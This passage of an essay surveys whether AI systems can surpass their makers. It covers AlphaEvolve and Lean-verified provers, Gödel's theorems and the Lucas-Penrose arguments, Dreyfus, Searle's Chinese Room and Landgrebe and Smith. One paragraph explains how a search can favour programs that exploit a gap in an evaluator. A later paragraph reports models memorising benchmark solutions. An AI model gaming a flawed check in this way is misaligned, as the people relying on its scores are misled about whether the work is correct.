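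AlphaEvolve has surpassed the whole team that made it on some tasks of this kind. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the mathematician Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. The computer scientist Ernest Davis counts thirteen mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve succeeded, compared with four for its predecessor, FunSearch.

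Mathematicians have also used AlphaEvolve in a way that closely resembles Ashby's gardener choosing a sieve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a "search mode" in which AlphaEvolve selects among programs that are themselves search methods. The chosen program then selects the mathematical object.

The system differs from Ashby's scheme mainly in that its proposals come from a language model. Because the model has learned from human writing, its suggestions are far better than random ones. In Ashby's terms, its prior knowledge narrows the search. Part of the system's ability therefore comes from people, and part from the scoring, which can select a program that no human had written or would have expected to work.

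Good proposals seem to matter more than Ashby allowed. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) found that a shortage of high-quality ideas can hold back the search in broader scientific fields, and so added a research stage before the system writes code. The evolutionary procedure may matter less. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reached the conclusion stated in its title, which recalls Wiesner's remark that a simpler method of trial would do as well as Ashby's. A simpler method still needs a way to judge which of its programs are better.

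*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that the user has to supply this test. Any gap in it can mislead the whole search. If an evaluator is meant to check that a curve never falls below zero but tests only a thousand points, a program can get full marks with a curve that dips below zero between them. The search would then favor programs that are better at exploiting the gap.

Newer systems close some of these gaps by requiring a proof. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) described teams of AI agents that improve quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. The agents made some operations up to 290 times more efficient and proved their algorithms correct in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, according to Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum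 algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026). Another DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, searches for mathematical proofs and has a program check the reasoning. Zhang (2026) reported in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* that it solved nine previously unsolved problems. A proof checker is about as reliable as a test of success can be, but people still have to check that the theorem is the one they need, because Lean also accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement.

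## Does Gödel's theorem limit machines but not people?

A proof checker such as Lean works from a fixed set of axioms and rules. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no such set can settle every question about whole numbers. Lucas later argued that this limit applies to machines but not to people. If he is right, a machine's makers will always be able to settle some questions about whole numbers that the machine cannot, however much it learns.

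### The two incompleteness theorems

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules from which a machine can derive theorems mechanically. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and that statement's negation. Gödel's theorems cover every formal system T that contains a modest amount of arithmetic:

- First theorem: if T is consistent, there is a statement about whole numbers that T can neither prove nor disprove.
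- Second theorem: if T is consistent, T cannot prove that T is consistent.

Gödel at first needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency to prove part of the first theorem, but J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough. As Sieg explains in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* (2020), Gödel thought the theorems became completely general only through Turing's work, which gave an exact definition of a formal system.

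Gödel's proof turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Each symbol gets a number, and a formula's number is the product of successive primes, each raised to the number of the corresponding symbol. If "0" is 1 and "=" is 2, the formula 0 = 0 becomes 2^1 × 3^2 × 5^1 = 90. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a number too, and a calculation in T can determine whether a given number codes a correct proof of a given formula. "This formula has no proof in T" then means that no whole number has a certain arithmetical property.

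Gödel used substitution to make a formula about itself:

1. Let F(x) be the formula "no number codes a proof of what results from putting x into the gap in formula number x".
2. F(x) has a number of its own, say f.
3. Put f into the gap in F(x), and call the result G.
4. G means that no number codes a proof of what results from putting f into the gap in formula number f. But that result is G itself.

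So G is true exactly when T has no proof of G. If T proved G, some number would code the proof. A calculation in T would confirm this, so T would also prove that G has a proof, which is the negation of G. A consistent T therefore can't prove G, so G is true. The second theorem follows because this reasoning can be carried out within T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent T can't do.

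A consistent theory can still contain false statements. If T is consistent, it remains consistent after adding the false axiom "T is inconsistent", because T cannot prove its own consistency.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from the first theorem that no machine is a complete model of the mind:

1. A machine has a definite set of rules and starting assumptions. Someone could write these down as a formal system whose theorems are the statements the machine can produce as true.
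2. If the system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can't produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine can't.
5. The same reasoning works against any machine that anyone proposes, so no machine can do everything a mind can do.

Lucas considered several ways to improve the machine. A random element doesn't help, because it may choose only among valid steps. For example, the machine may add a random number to both sides of an equation, but not a different number to each side. Adding the Gödel sentence as a new axiom produces a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. An operator that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever is still a finite rule, so the resulting system also has a Gödel sentence. Lucas compared the dispute to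 a game he thought he would always win, in which the mechanist must first name a machine and Lucas then points out something it can't do.

### Turing's reply

In 1950, Turing had already discussed what he called the mathematical objection. He preferred to base it on his own theorem, which is directly about machines. Suppose a machine M answers yes-or-no questions. An engineer builds a second machine, D, which sends M the question of whether D will ever answer yes. D answers yes if M replies no, and stays silent forever if M replies yes. Either reply is wrong, so M must answer wrongly or not at all. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect on his earlier article, Lucas (2003) agreed that Turing's theorem was easier to prove and applied more naturally to machines, but said he had chosen Gödel's because it gave him something more.

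Turing first answered that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits. The example of D supports him. If D puts its question to a woman called Alice and does the opposite of what she says, Alice can't give a correct reply either, though everyone watching can see what D will do. Lucas could object that Alice knows the answer but can't say it. But D has access only to her reply, whereas the engineer can build all of M into D. If someone could build a complete working copy of Alice into D, she might be in the same position as M. Lucas and his opponents disagree about whether such a copy is possible.

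Turing also pointed out that people often give wrong answers, and that finding a question one machine can't answer correctly doesn't make someone superior to all machines, because another machine may be able to answer it. Lucas replied that the issue was whether minds and machines are the same, not which are superior, and that a mechanist has to choose one machine and stick to it. That is a fair reply if the question is sameness, but it doesn't show that people must remain more intelligent than machines, because a machine could differ from a person in one small way and still be far more intelligent.

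In his 1951 talk *A Heretical Theory*, Turing conceded that however a machine is built, there will be cases where it gives no answer and a mathematician could. But he thought the machine would be more reliable, and that mathematicians' mistakes were an unavoidable consequence of their ability to sometimes find an entirely new method. He had told a London audience in 1947 that a machine can't be both infallible and intelligent, and that the theorems show nothing about machines that aren't expected to be infallible.

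The logician Hartley Rogers had suggested a fallible machine of this sort, which would provisionally adopt unproved statements and drop any that led to contradictions. Lucas replied that such a machine still follows rules, so he could find its Gödel sentence as before, but that conclusion is too hasty. Suppose the machine starts from consistent axioms and works through every statement of arithmetic in order. It accepts each one unless it finds a conflict with statements it accepted earlier, and it revises its verdicts whenever a conflict turns up later. It changes its verdict on each statement only a finite number of times, and the statements it finally accepts are consistent and settle every question in arithmetic.

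Gödel's theorem doesn't forbid this, because the machine's final verdicts don't form a formal system. Nobody has a general way to tell when the machine has changed its mind for the last time, so nobody can list its final verdicts mechanically. A theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski implies that some of these verdicts are false. Lucas saw that such a machine might accept the negation of a Gödel sentence, and he thought this disqualified it as a model of the mind. That follows only if people never settle permanently on a false statement, which he didn't prove.

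### Consistent, or known to be consistent?

The third step of Lucas's argument has a gap that Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960, in reply to an earlier version of the same idea. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the sentence G is true if T is consistent, and T can prove this conditional too. To establish G itself, which T can't do, a person has to know that T is consistent.

Fermat's last theorem shows how hard it can be to know whether a machine is consistent. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Suppose that in 1961 a mechanist had given Lucas a machine whose axioms were those of ordinary arithmetic plus Fermat's last theorem. If the theorem were false, the machine could check a counterexample by calculation and would contradict itself. If the theorem were true, the machine would be consistent because all its axioms would be true.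 To know that this machine's Gödel sentence was true, Lucas would have had to know that Fermat was right. Mathematicians established that in the 1990s through a long and difficult proof that did not follow Gödel's reasoning.

Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, so the theorem doesn't limit it. Lucas replied that people contradict themselves by mistake, not as a policy. They withdraw a contradiction when they notice it, and they won't assert just anything. This is a good reason to deny that people are like a system that proves everything, but their beliefs could still contain contradictions they haven't noticed. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years deriving arithmetic from principles he thought were sound, until Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction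 in them in 1902.

Lucas accepted that even simple arithmetic might turn out to be inconsistent. But he argued that thinking is impossible unless we assume that we are consistent, and that the second theorem rules out only a formal proof from inside the system, so a mind can still support its own consistency with informal arguments. That seems reasonable, and most mathematicians are confident that arithmetic is consistent. But a machine can also print informal arguments, or be given the consistency of arithmetic as an extra axiom. Lucas needs the mind to be reliably right about the consistency of every machine that someone might propose as its equal, including very complicated ones.

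The computer scientist John Case also objects that turning the description of a formal system into its Gödel sentence is a mechanical procedure, so a person's ability to do it is no evidence that the person isn't a machine. In *Directions for Computability Theory Beyond Pure Mathematical*, Case reduces many such arguments to "I know an algorithm; therefore, I'm not a machine." Lucas would say that this leaves out his claim that he can also see that the sentence is true. But the dispute then returns to how he knows that the system is consistent.

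### A machine that doesn't know which machine it is

If a mechanist tells Lucas that a machine M matches his mind, and Lucas knows that he himself is consistent, he can conclude that M is consistent without inspecting it. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf showed that little follows from this.

Suppose that a mathematician, Ruth, can prove exactly the same statements as M, and that she can prove that her own methods are consistent. If she could also prove that she matches M, she could prove that M is consistent, and from that prove M's Gödel sentence. But M can't prove that sentence, so neither can Ruth, which means she can't prove that she matches M. She may still match it, so the argument allows a person to be a machine, provided that the person can't prove which one.

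Later work supports Benacerraf. The logician William Reinhardt studied formal theories of what an ideal mathematician can know. He showed that she can't know that any particular machine produces exactly the statements she knows. In 2000 Timothy Carlson proved that she can consistently know that some machine does, much as a detective can be sure that one of the guests stole a necklace without knowing which. In Lucas's game, the mechanist has to name the machine, and so has to claim more than mechanism requires.

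In his 1951 Gibbs Lecture, Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas. He concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are "absolutely unsolvable Diophantine problems" (quoted in Barcsák, 2025, *The Ethics of Logic*). A Diophantine problem asks about whole-number solutions to equations. Such a problem is absolutely unsolvable if the human mind could never find a proof that settles it, whatever axioms people came to accept.

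Suppose some finite machine produces exactly the mathematics that the human mind could ever prove, and that all of it is true. The machine has a Gödel sentence that is true but that it can't prove, so people can't prove it either. Therefore, either the mind is not equivalent to a machine, or there are mathematical problems it can never solve. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, separates this disjunction from the stronger claim of Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose that Gödel's theorems prove the mind is not equivalent to a machine.

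According to Sieg, Gödel claimed as early as 1939 that machines would never replace human mathematicians, and in the 1970s he still rejected the idea that some questions about numbers are beyond the human mind. He thought the mind is constantly developing and might keep finding stronger axioms about infinite sets, but he admitted that nobody could yet describe a definite procedure for finding them. He also accused Turing of assuming that the mind is static. Sieg thinks Gödel misread Turing, whose 1936 paper analysed only people who calculate by fixed rules, and who by 1948 was looking for ways to give machines what he called initiative.

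The mind in Gödel's disjunction is also an ideal one that has unlimited time and memory and makes no mistakes. All the people who will ever live will prove only a finite number of theorems, and a machine could in principle store and print any finite list of them. Gödel's theorems don't show that actual people will ever prove something that no machine can.

### Penrose's two versions

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Mathematicians can convince one another by giving reasons, so he inferred that if they judge truth by algorithms, those algorithms must all be equivalent. If they knew what the algorithm was and knew that it was sound, meaning that it led only to truths, they would also know that its Gödel sentence was true, which the algorithm couldn't establish. He concluded that mathematicians don't judge truth by any algorithm they could know to be sound. As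 Benacerraf's argument suggests, they might still use an algorithm whose soundness they can't know.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose argued that such an unknowable algorithm was very implausible, partly because natural selection had no reason to equip our ancestors with one for advanced mathematics. He also gave a new argument that seems to avoid the problem altogether. In it, a mathematician reasons about a formal system F:

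1. She supposes, for the sake of argument, that F captures every method of proof open to her.
2. She trusts her methods, so on this supposition F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the supposition itself added as an axiom. On the same supposition, F′ is also sound.
4. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ can't prove it.
5. But she has just derived that sentence from the supposition by her own methods, so F′ should be able to prove it.
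6. This is a contradiction, so F doesn't capture her methods.

She only supposes that she matches F, so she never has to know it. If the argument works, it shows that she doesn't match any formal system. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how Penrose went on to conclude from his Gödelian arguments that consciousness must arise from quantum processes.

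The logician Solomon Feferman was already convinced that a computational model of the mind was extremely implausible, but he found that the case in *Shadows of the Mind* did nothing to strengthen that conviction. *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman, 1995) lists technical errors in Penrose's handling of the logic. In his 1996 reply, Penrose accepted corrections but held that they didn't affect his main conclusions. He also argued that mathematicians' errors don't matter much, because mathematicians can in principle recognise and correct them. That may be true of any single error, but Penrose's main argument needs a guarantee that no errors remain.

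The philosopher David Chalmers made a more damaging objection in 1995. He argued that the contradiction comes from the mathematician's certainty that her methods are sound, not from supposing that she matches F. Informally, let S be the statement "I will never accept S by a method I trust completely". If she accepted S by such a method, S would be false and a trusted method would have misled her. She is certain that this can't happen, so she concludes that she will never accept S in this way. But that conclusion is S itself, so she has just accepted S by a method she trusts, which makes S false. This reasoning doesn't assume that she is a machine. If her certainty alone leads to contradiction, then a contradiction derived from that certainty and the assumption that she matches F is no evidence that the mind isn't a machine.

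Penrose answered that he needed this certainty only for a narrow class of mathematical statements, such as the claim that a particular calculation never ends. Gödel sentences belong to this class. But the step from F to F′ depends on reasoning soundly with the supposition that F captures all her methods, and that supposition does not obviously belong to the class.

Attempts to make the new argument precise have run into the same difficulty. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, finds that it requires notions of truth and provability that apply to statements about truth and provability. Unrestricted, such notions lead to paradoxes like S, so Koellner works in a system called DTK, which restricts them. Gödel's disjunction is provable in DTK, but neither half of it can be proved or refuted there. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, shows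 that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of Penrose's argument. He constructs a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy succeeds, but he considers the resulting argument implausible.

Most logicians who have written about these arguments reject them. Raatikainen traces the criticism back to Gödel and Turing themselves. Feferman's example shows that the disagreement isn't only between people who believe in thinking machines and people who don't.

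### Systems that prove more than their predecessors

The second theorem also gives a recipe for stronger systems. Start with ordinary arithmetic, T₀, and assume that its axioms are true:

- T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom "T₀ is consistent".
- T₂ is T₁ plus the axiom "T₁ is consistent".
- T₃ is T₂ plus the axiom "T₂ is consistent", and so on.

Each system proves everything the one before it proves, and at least one more truth. For example, T₁ proves in a single line that T₀ is consistent, which T₀ can't prove. T₁ also has much shorter proofs of some theorems that T₀ can already prove. A further system, T_ω, combines the axioms of all the numbered systems. It can't prove its own consistency either, so the process can start again from there.

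Turing studied such towers in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939. Many open problems ask whether every whole number has some property that a computer can check. Turing showed that if the answer is yes, a suitable tower proves it just one level above T_ω. A program has to list the infinitely many axioms of T_ω, and Turing's program also checks the numbers one by one. While they all have the property, it lists the usual axioms. If it ever found an exception, it would add an axiom that made the system inconsistent. The next level assumes that the system is consistent, and so proves that there is no exception. But to know that the program lists only the axioms of the intended tower, one must already know the answer to the problem, so the tower doesn't help to find it.

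This weakens Lucas's claim that the mind can always go one better. Going one better than T₀ or T₁ is easy. Much higher up, someone has to judge whether a complicated program describes a legitimate level, and this can be as hard as any open problem in mathematics. Good made a similar objection to Lucas in the late 1960s. People may be better at such judgements than any given machine, but Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think they can always judge correctly.

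Myhill connected stronger provers with von Neumann's self-reproducing machines, which can build offspring more capable than themselves. In a 1964 paper, *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction*, he considered several variants of these machines. Case describes one as a line of machines that "deterministically evolve with each generation a better automatic theorem prover". Because the process is deterministic, the improvement doesn't depend on lucky changes to the tape.

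The tower shows how such a line could work. Suppose the first machine has a prover for T₀ and a rule for building its successor by copying everything and adding the axiom that the parent's system is consistent. The parent can't prove this axiom, but it can write it down. The second machine then proves theorems of T₁, the third proves theorems of T₂, and so on without end. Every machine in the line surpasses its immediate maker at proving arithmetical truths.

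The advantage over the original designer is less clear. Someone who wrote the rule and trusts T₀ already has good reason to accept every axiom that the descendants will use. Each descendant can prove more than the one before, but all their theorems belong to a single system, T_ω, which is fixed by the first machine's design. No descendant ever proves the Gödel sentence of T_ω.

The result also requires the first machine's axioms to be sound. Suppose the machine uses arithmetic plus the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent". This system is consistent, but it implies its own inconsistency. The machine's offspring adds the axiom that this system is consistent, and so contradicts itself. It can then prove every statement, including 0 = 1, so its proofs are worthless even though it proves more theorems than its parent.

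Myhill wrote in 1952 that the theorems of Gödel and of the logician Alonzo Church were psychological laws, which suggests he thought they applied to people. When Case discussed this with him many years later, Myhill no longer favoured the idea that people are essentially algorithmic.

### How much would the limit matter?

If Lucas was right after all, a person could always beat any given machine on one kind of question. No machine could then surpass people in every respect, at least if this kind of question counts. Lucas himself called the question "niggling" and allowed that a machine might do better than a human mind in nearly all other respects. Such a limit would not have stopped AI systems in 2026 from proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

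Even the one guaranteed win over a machine would be hard to achieve in practice, because a person needs a complete description of the machine as a formal system to find its Gödel sentence. For a trained model with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, that description would be far too long for anyone to read, and the person would need another machine to work out the sentence.

Lucas also allowed that people might build something his argument doesn't cover. He agreed with Turing that a complex enough system might start to behave in ways that nobody could predict from its parts, and might even answer the Gödel question correctly. He would have called such a system a mind and not a machine, even if it was made from valves and relays. His argument doesn't rule out such a mind being more intelligent than its builders.

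## Does human intelligence rest on something no program can have?

Lucas looked for the difference between people and machines in arithmetic, which has exact rules. Other critics have looked at abilities that seem to have no rules, such as recognising a friend or following a story. Dreyfus denied that a digital computer could perform as well as people at many kinds of work. Searle denied that a program could understand anything, however well it performed. More recently, a group of researchers claimed to have proved that nobody could in practice build a machine that behaves like a human. Only a limit on performance would stop a machine from doing better than its makers.

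### Skills that nobody can write down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that much human skill is tacit, meaning that people have it but can't state it as rules. He later wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". In one of his examples, a cyclist who tips to one side steers towards that side to stay upright. For a given angle of tilt, the sharpness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a rider going twice as fast needs a curve only a quarter as sharp. Almost no cyclist could state this rule, and knowing it wouldn't help a beginner to stay on.

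Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT in the 1960s, developed a similar view into a case against artificial intelligence. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, traced the opposite view back to Plato, who thought that all knowledge must be stateable in explicit definitions. By that standard, a cook who goes by taste knows nothing. Dreyfus believed that researchers remained optimistic about thinking computers because they accepted four assumptions:

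- The biological assumption is that the brain works with on-off signals, like a computer's switches. Dreyfus replied that it might well work with continuous quantities instead.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind applies rules to separate pieces of information, whatever the neurons are doing. Dreyfus thought that experiments had not shown this.
- The epistemological assumption is that someone could write rules that reproduce intelligent behaviour, even if people don't follow those rules themselves. Dreyfus replied that a rule needs a further rule for when to apply it, and that this has to stop somewhere, in a practical grasp of the situation.
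- The ontological assumption is that everything relevant to intelligent behaviour consists of separate facts, each with a meaning of its own, which a program could store. Dreyfus replied that what a fact means, and whether it matters, depends on the situation.

The first two assumptions are about how people work. Even if both are false, a computer might still outperform people by working differently, as a crane does in lifting. Dreyfus's argument that computers can't match human performance therefore depends on the other two assumptions being false.

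In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation, gave an example that shows why the case seemed strong. A boy looks for his toy box and finds it, and the story continues, "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that this is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A programmer could add a rule about the sizes of boxes and pens, but other sentences would require other facts, and nobody could list them all in advance.

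Dreyfus thought people avoid this problem because they have bodies, live in situations they already understand, and have needs that make some things matter to them. Chairs, for instance, have no fixed shape. People recognise them partly because people get tired and have bodies that bend in the right places for sitting. Dreyfus thought a digital computer was the wrong machine for creating an artificial mind, but he didn't think creating one was impossible. Anthony Oettinger's preface to the book quotes him as seeing no reason in principle why someone couldn't build an artificial agent with a body, from components "sufficiently like those which make up a human being".

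### Dreyfus plays chess

Dreyfus had already made some of these claims in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and argued that people could program digital computers for only two of them. He put checkers in one of those two, but chess in an area that he thought would require an entirely different kind of computer. He also reported that a ten-year-old had beaten a chess program and wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

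In 1967 Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, arranged for Dreyfus to play a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt, and the program won easily. A newsletter for researchers printed the game with Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact about existing programs, not made a prediction.

Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, argued that this defence left Dreyfus with a dilemma. If Greenblatt's program was not significant because it was no world champion and didn't think like a human, Dreyfus was denying only that computers would be superhuman or humanlike, and he had no reason to call researchers deluded for hoping to match ordinary human competence. If the program was significant, his method for finding computers' limits had already failed once, and he needed to explain why anyone should trust it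 elsewhere.

The loss showed that a digital computer could beat one amateur at a game Dreyfus had placed beyond its reach, and that the difficulties of the early 1960s were poor evidence of a permanent barrier. Papert complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the first small ones, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997 showed that a computer could beat even the best human players at chess.

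But neither game tested Dreyfus's point about relevance, because everything that matters in chess is on the board. His example was betting on horses. A horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner, and there is always some further fact that could decide the race. A machine can't examine infinitely many facts. If it leaves some out, Dreyfus argued, it will sometimes do worse than an intelligent human.

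Papert replied that any human gambler also leaves facts out and sometimes does worse than other gamblers. Dreyfus's argument therefore ruled out only a machine that never misses anything, and people miss things too. This is a good answer to the claim that machines must fall short of people, but it doesn't explain how people ignore goldenrod on most days and think of it when it matters. In 1968 nobody knew how to make a program do that.

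Greenblatt's program also played differently from people, since it relied on searching through far more moves. Dreyfus could fairly point this out, but it doesn't show that the program played badly. Papert warned against judging what a machine can do by how our own thinking feels. He noted that a clear blue sky looks perfectly smooth to us, although we see it with a retina made of separate cells.

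### When nobody has to state the rules

The argument that tacit skill sets a limit on computers depends on the premise that a programmer has to state the rules of a skill before a computer can have it. That premise is false, because engineers can train a program to recognise faces from labelled photographs without writing down what a face looks like. The computer still follows exact rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not descriptions of facial features.

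Bar-Hillel's sentence no longer causes trouble, because language models learn from text which kind of pen can hold a toy box. Machines have even learned some physical skill. Papert had mocked Dreyfus for suggesting that a robot arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their robot arm had won 13 of 29 matches against human players, though it lost every match against the advanced players.

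In a 1988 essay with his brother Stuart, and in the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus treated neural networks as escaping his original objection, because they could acquire a skill without anyone stating its rules. He now worried about how they would generalise, since any set of examples fits many patterns and a network might pick one that no human would. The brothers told a story, probably a legend, about a network trained to spot tanks in photographs. It failed on new pictures because it had learned to recognise the weather, which was the same in all the training photographs with tanks.

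They concluded that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs, desires and emotions and had a humanlike body. This now looks too strong for typed conversation, because GPT-4.5, which has no body, passed as human in Jones and Bergen's experiment. A defender of Dreyfus can reply that the model got its sense of what matters from the writing of people who do have bodies. That is probably right and helps explain the model's ability, but the model still passed without having a body itself. Weizenbaum also thought that some experiences are open only to humans, though he used this mainly to argue about which decisions people should give to machines.

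Dreyfus's original argument was about how well machines could perform, so later systems count against it. The surviving claim is that a machine without a human life will not be entirely like a human, and will make some mistakes no human would make.

### Searle's Chinese Room

This kind of evidence can't refute Searle's argument, because he grants from the start that the machine performs well. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he discussed programs that answered questions about short stories. One story might be about a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. If asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a good program answers no, although the story doesn't say. Some researchers said such a program understood the story.

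Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a story and questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know at all. He also has a rule book in English that tells him which Chinese symbols to pass out in response to the ones that come in. The rules mention only the shapes of the symbols. They are so good, and he follows them so well, that people outside can't tell his answers from those of a native speaker. His argument is short:

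1. Searle does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
2. He doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The systems reply is that Searle is only one part of a system that includes the rule book and the paper he works on. A Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese even though no single neuron in it does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not know that one of the symbols meant "hamburger".

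This answer assumes that Searle would understand anything understood by a system inside him. Defenders of the systems reply deny that, and suggest that his head would then house a second mind, which understands Chinese but not English. Searle found this absurd. It is certainly strange, but so is the idea of a person memorising such a program. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that Jones and Bergen tested, performs about 800 billion additions and multiplications to produce each word or part of a word. At one a second, someone working by hand would need about 26,000 years to produce the first. Intuitions about what such a person would understand therefore don't seem very reliable.

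According to the robot reply, a program alone might not understand, but a computer in a robot with cameras for eyes and motors for limbs could, because its symbol for a hamburger would be connected to hamburgers. Dreyfus similarly emphasized the body. Searle answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. He would follow his rules as before, without knowing that some symbols came from a camera or that others moved the robot's arm. He added that people who make this reply give up the view he was attacking, since they admit that understanding takes more than a program.

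Searle considered the brain a kind of machine, and he allowed that another machine with the same causal powers could also think, even if it was not alive. But he argued that a program that simulates a mind does not thereby understand anything, just as a program that simulates a fire does not burn anything. Critics reply that some simulations do what they simulate, since a simulated calculator really does add. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like burning or more like adding.

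Searle's argument does not limit what a machine can do. If the rule book came from a machine that proves theorems no mathematician can prove, Searle would hand out correct proofs without understanding any of them, and the proof checker Lean would accept them all. A machine could outperform its makers at every kind of intellectual work without making his conclusion any stronger or weaker, so no later system can refute him by doing well on a test.

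His argument does matter to whether we should call such a machine more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's definition counts only the rewards a machine earns, so understanding is irrelevant to it. Someone who thinks that intelligence requires understanding can accept every result the machine achieves and still deny that it is intelligent. They would agree with a supporter of the definition about what the machine can do, but disagree about what to call it and perhaps about how to treat it.

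### Can anyone model a mind?

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a much stronger claim than Searle's. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that a machine whose intelligence equals or exceeds a human's is mathematically impossible. They kept this argument in the second edition (2025). It has four main steps:

1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system.
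2. To match it, engineers would need a mathematical model that predicts how that system behaves.
3. Nobody can construct an adequate model of a complex system.
4. So no machine can match human intelligence, let alone surpass it.

A complex system, in the technical sense used here, changes its own make-up over time, exchanges energy with its surroundings and behaves differently in different contexts. A jet engine is complicated but not complex, because engineers can write down equations for it.

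Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, base the third step on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, rolling one die a thousand times gives about the same average as rolling a thousand dice once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Suppose four players each start with £100 and each gets a different one of the four possible results of two rounds. They end up with £225, £90, £90 and £36. Their average has risen to £110.25, but three of the four have lost money. A single player who starts with £100 and wins 50 of 100 rounds is left with about 50p.

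A learning program is unreliable when its training data don't represent what it will meet later. A fraud detector trained on last year's thefts, for instance, may miss a new trick. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life is always like this, so no sample of past behaviour is adequate. But a process can be non-ergodic and still be described mathematically, as the gamble can in a few lines of arithmetic. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is a simple case, and argue that real complex systems also lack the recurring patterns that a model could use.

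They object that nobody will ever get the equations needed to calculate what the brain does, or measure the starting positions of its roughly 10^26 particles. They don't claim that a computer with the right equations would still be unable to do the calculation. Their objection is a direct challenge to Turing's plan of imitating the brain as a calculable machine. It is less of a challenge to his child machine, because a teacher doesn't need equations for the pupil's brain or their own.

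In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, attacks the second and third steps. He distinguishes emulating a system, which means reproducing how it works in detail, from simulating it, which means getting the same results by any method. For example, two programs can sort a list into the same order using different methods. A machine with general intelligence would only need to get results within the range of human ability, which wouldn't require copying a human brain.

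On the third step, Rapaport points out that the book shows at most that known kinds of mathematics are not enough, which is a practical obstacle rather than an impossibility. Smith nearly conceded this in a University at Buffalo press release, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022). He said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus, and that he and Landgrebe were "not holding our breath".

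Landgrebe and Smith also set a standard that people don't meet when they ask self-driving cars for the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that human drivers are far from perfect, and that what matters is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total, even if some are of new kinds. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compare a program's partial copy of the mind to a weather forecast, which only partly reproduces the weather. The comparison works against them, because computer forecasts model a complex system imperfectly and still predict next week's weather much better than any person can by looking at the sky.

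Landgrebe and Smith deny performance as well as understanding, so evidence from working systems is relevant. They argue that test scores are inflated because models have often seen the questions during training. Their main example is a set of programming problems that OpenAI stopped using in February 2026. The company had checked 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. It also found signs that models had memorised some of the solutions. Memorising raises a model's score, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which lowers it. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad tests don't prove their thesis.

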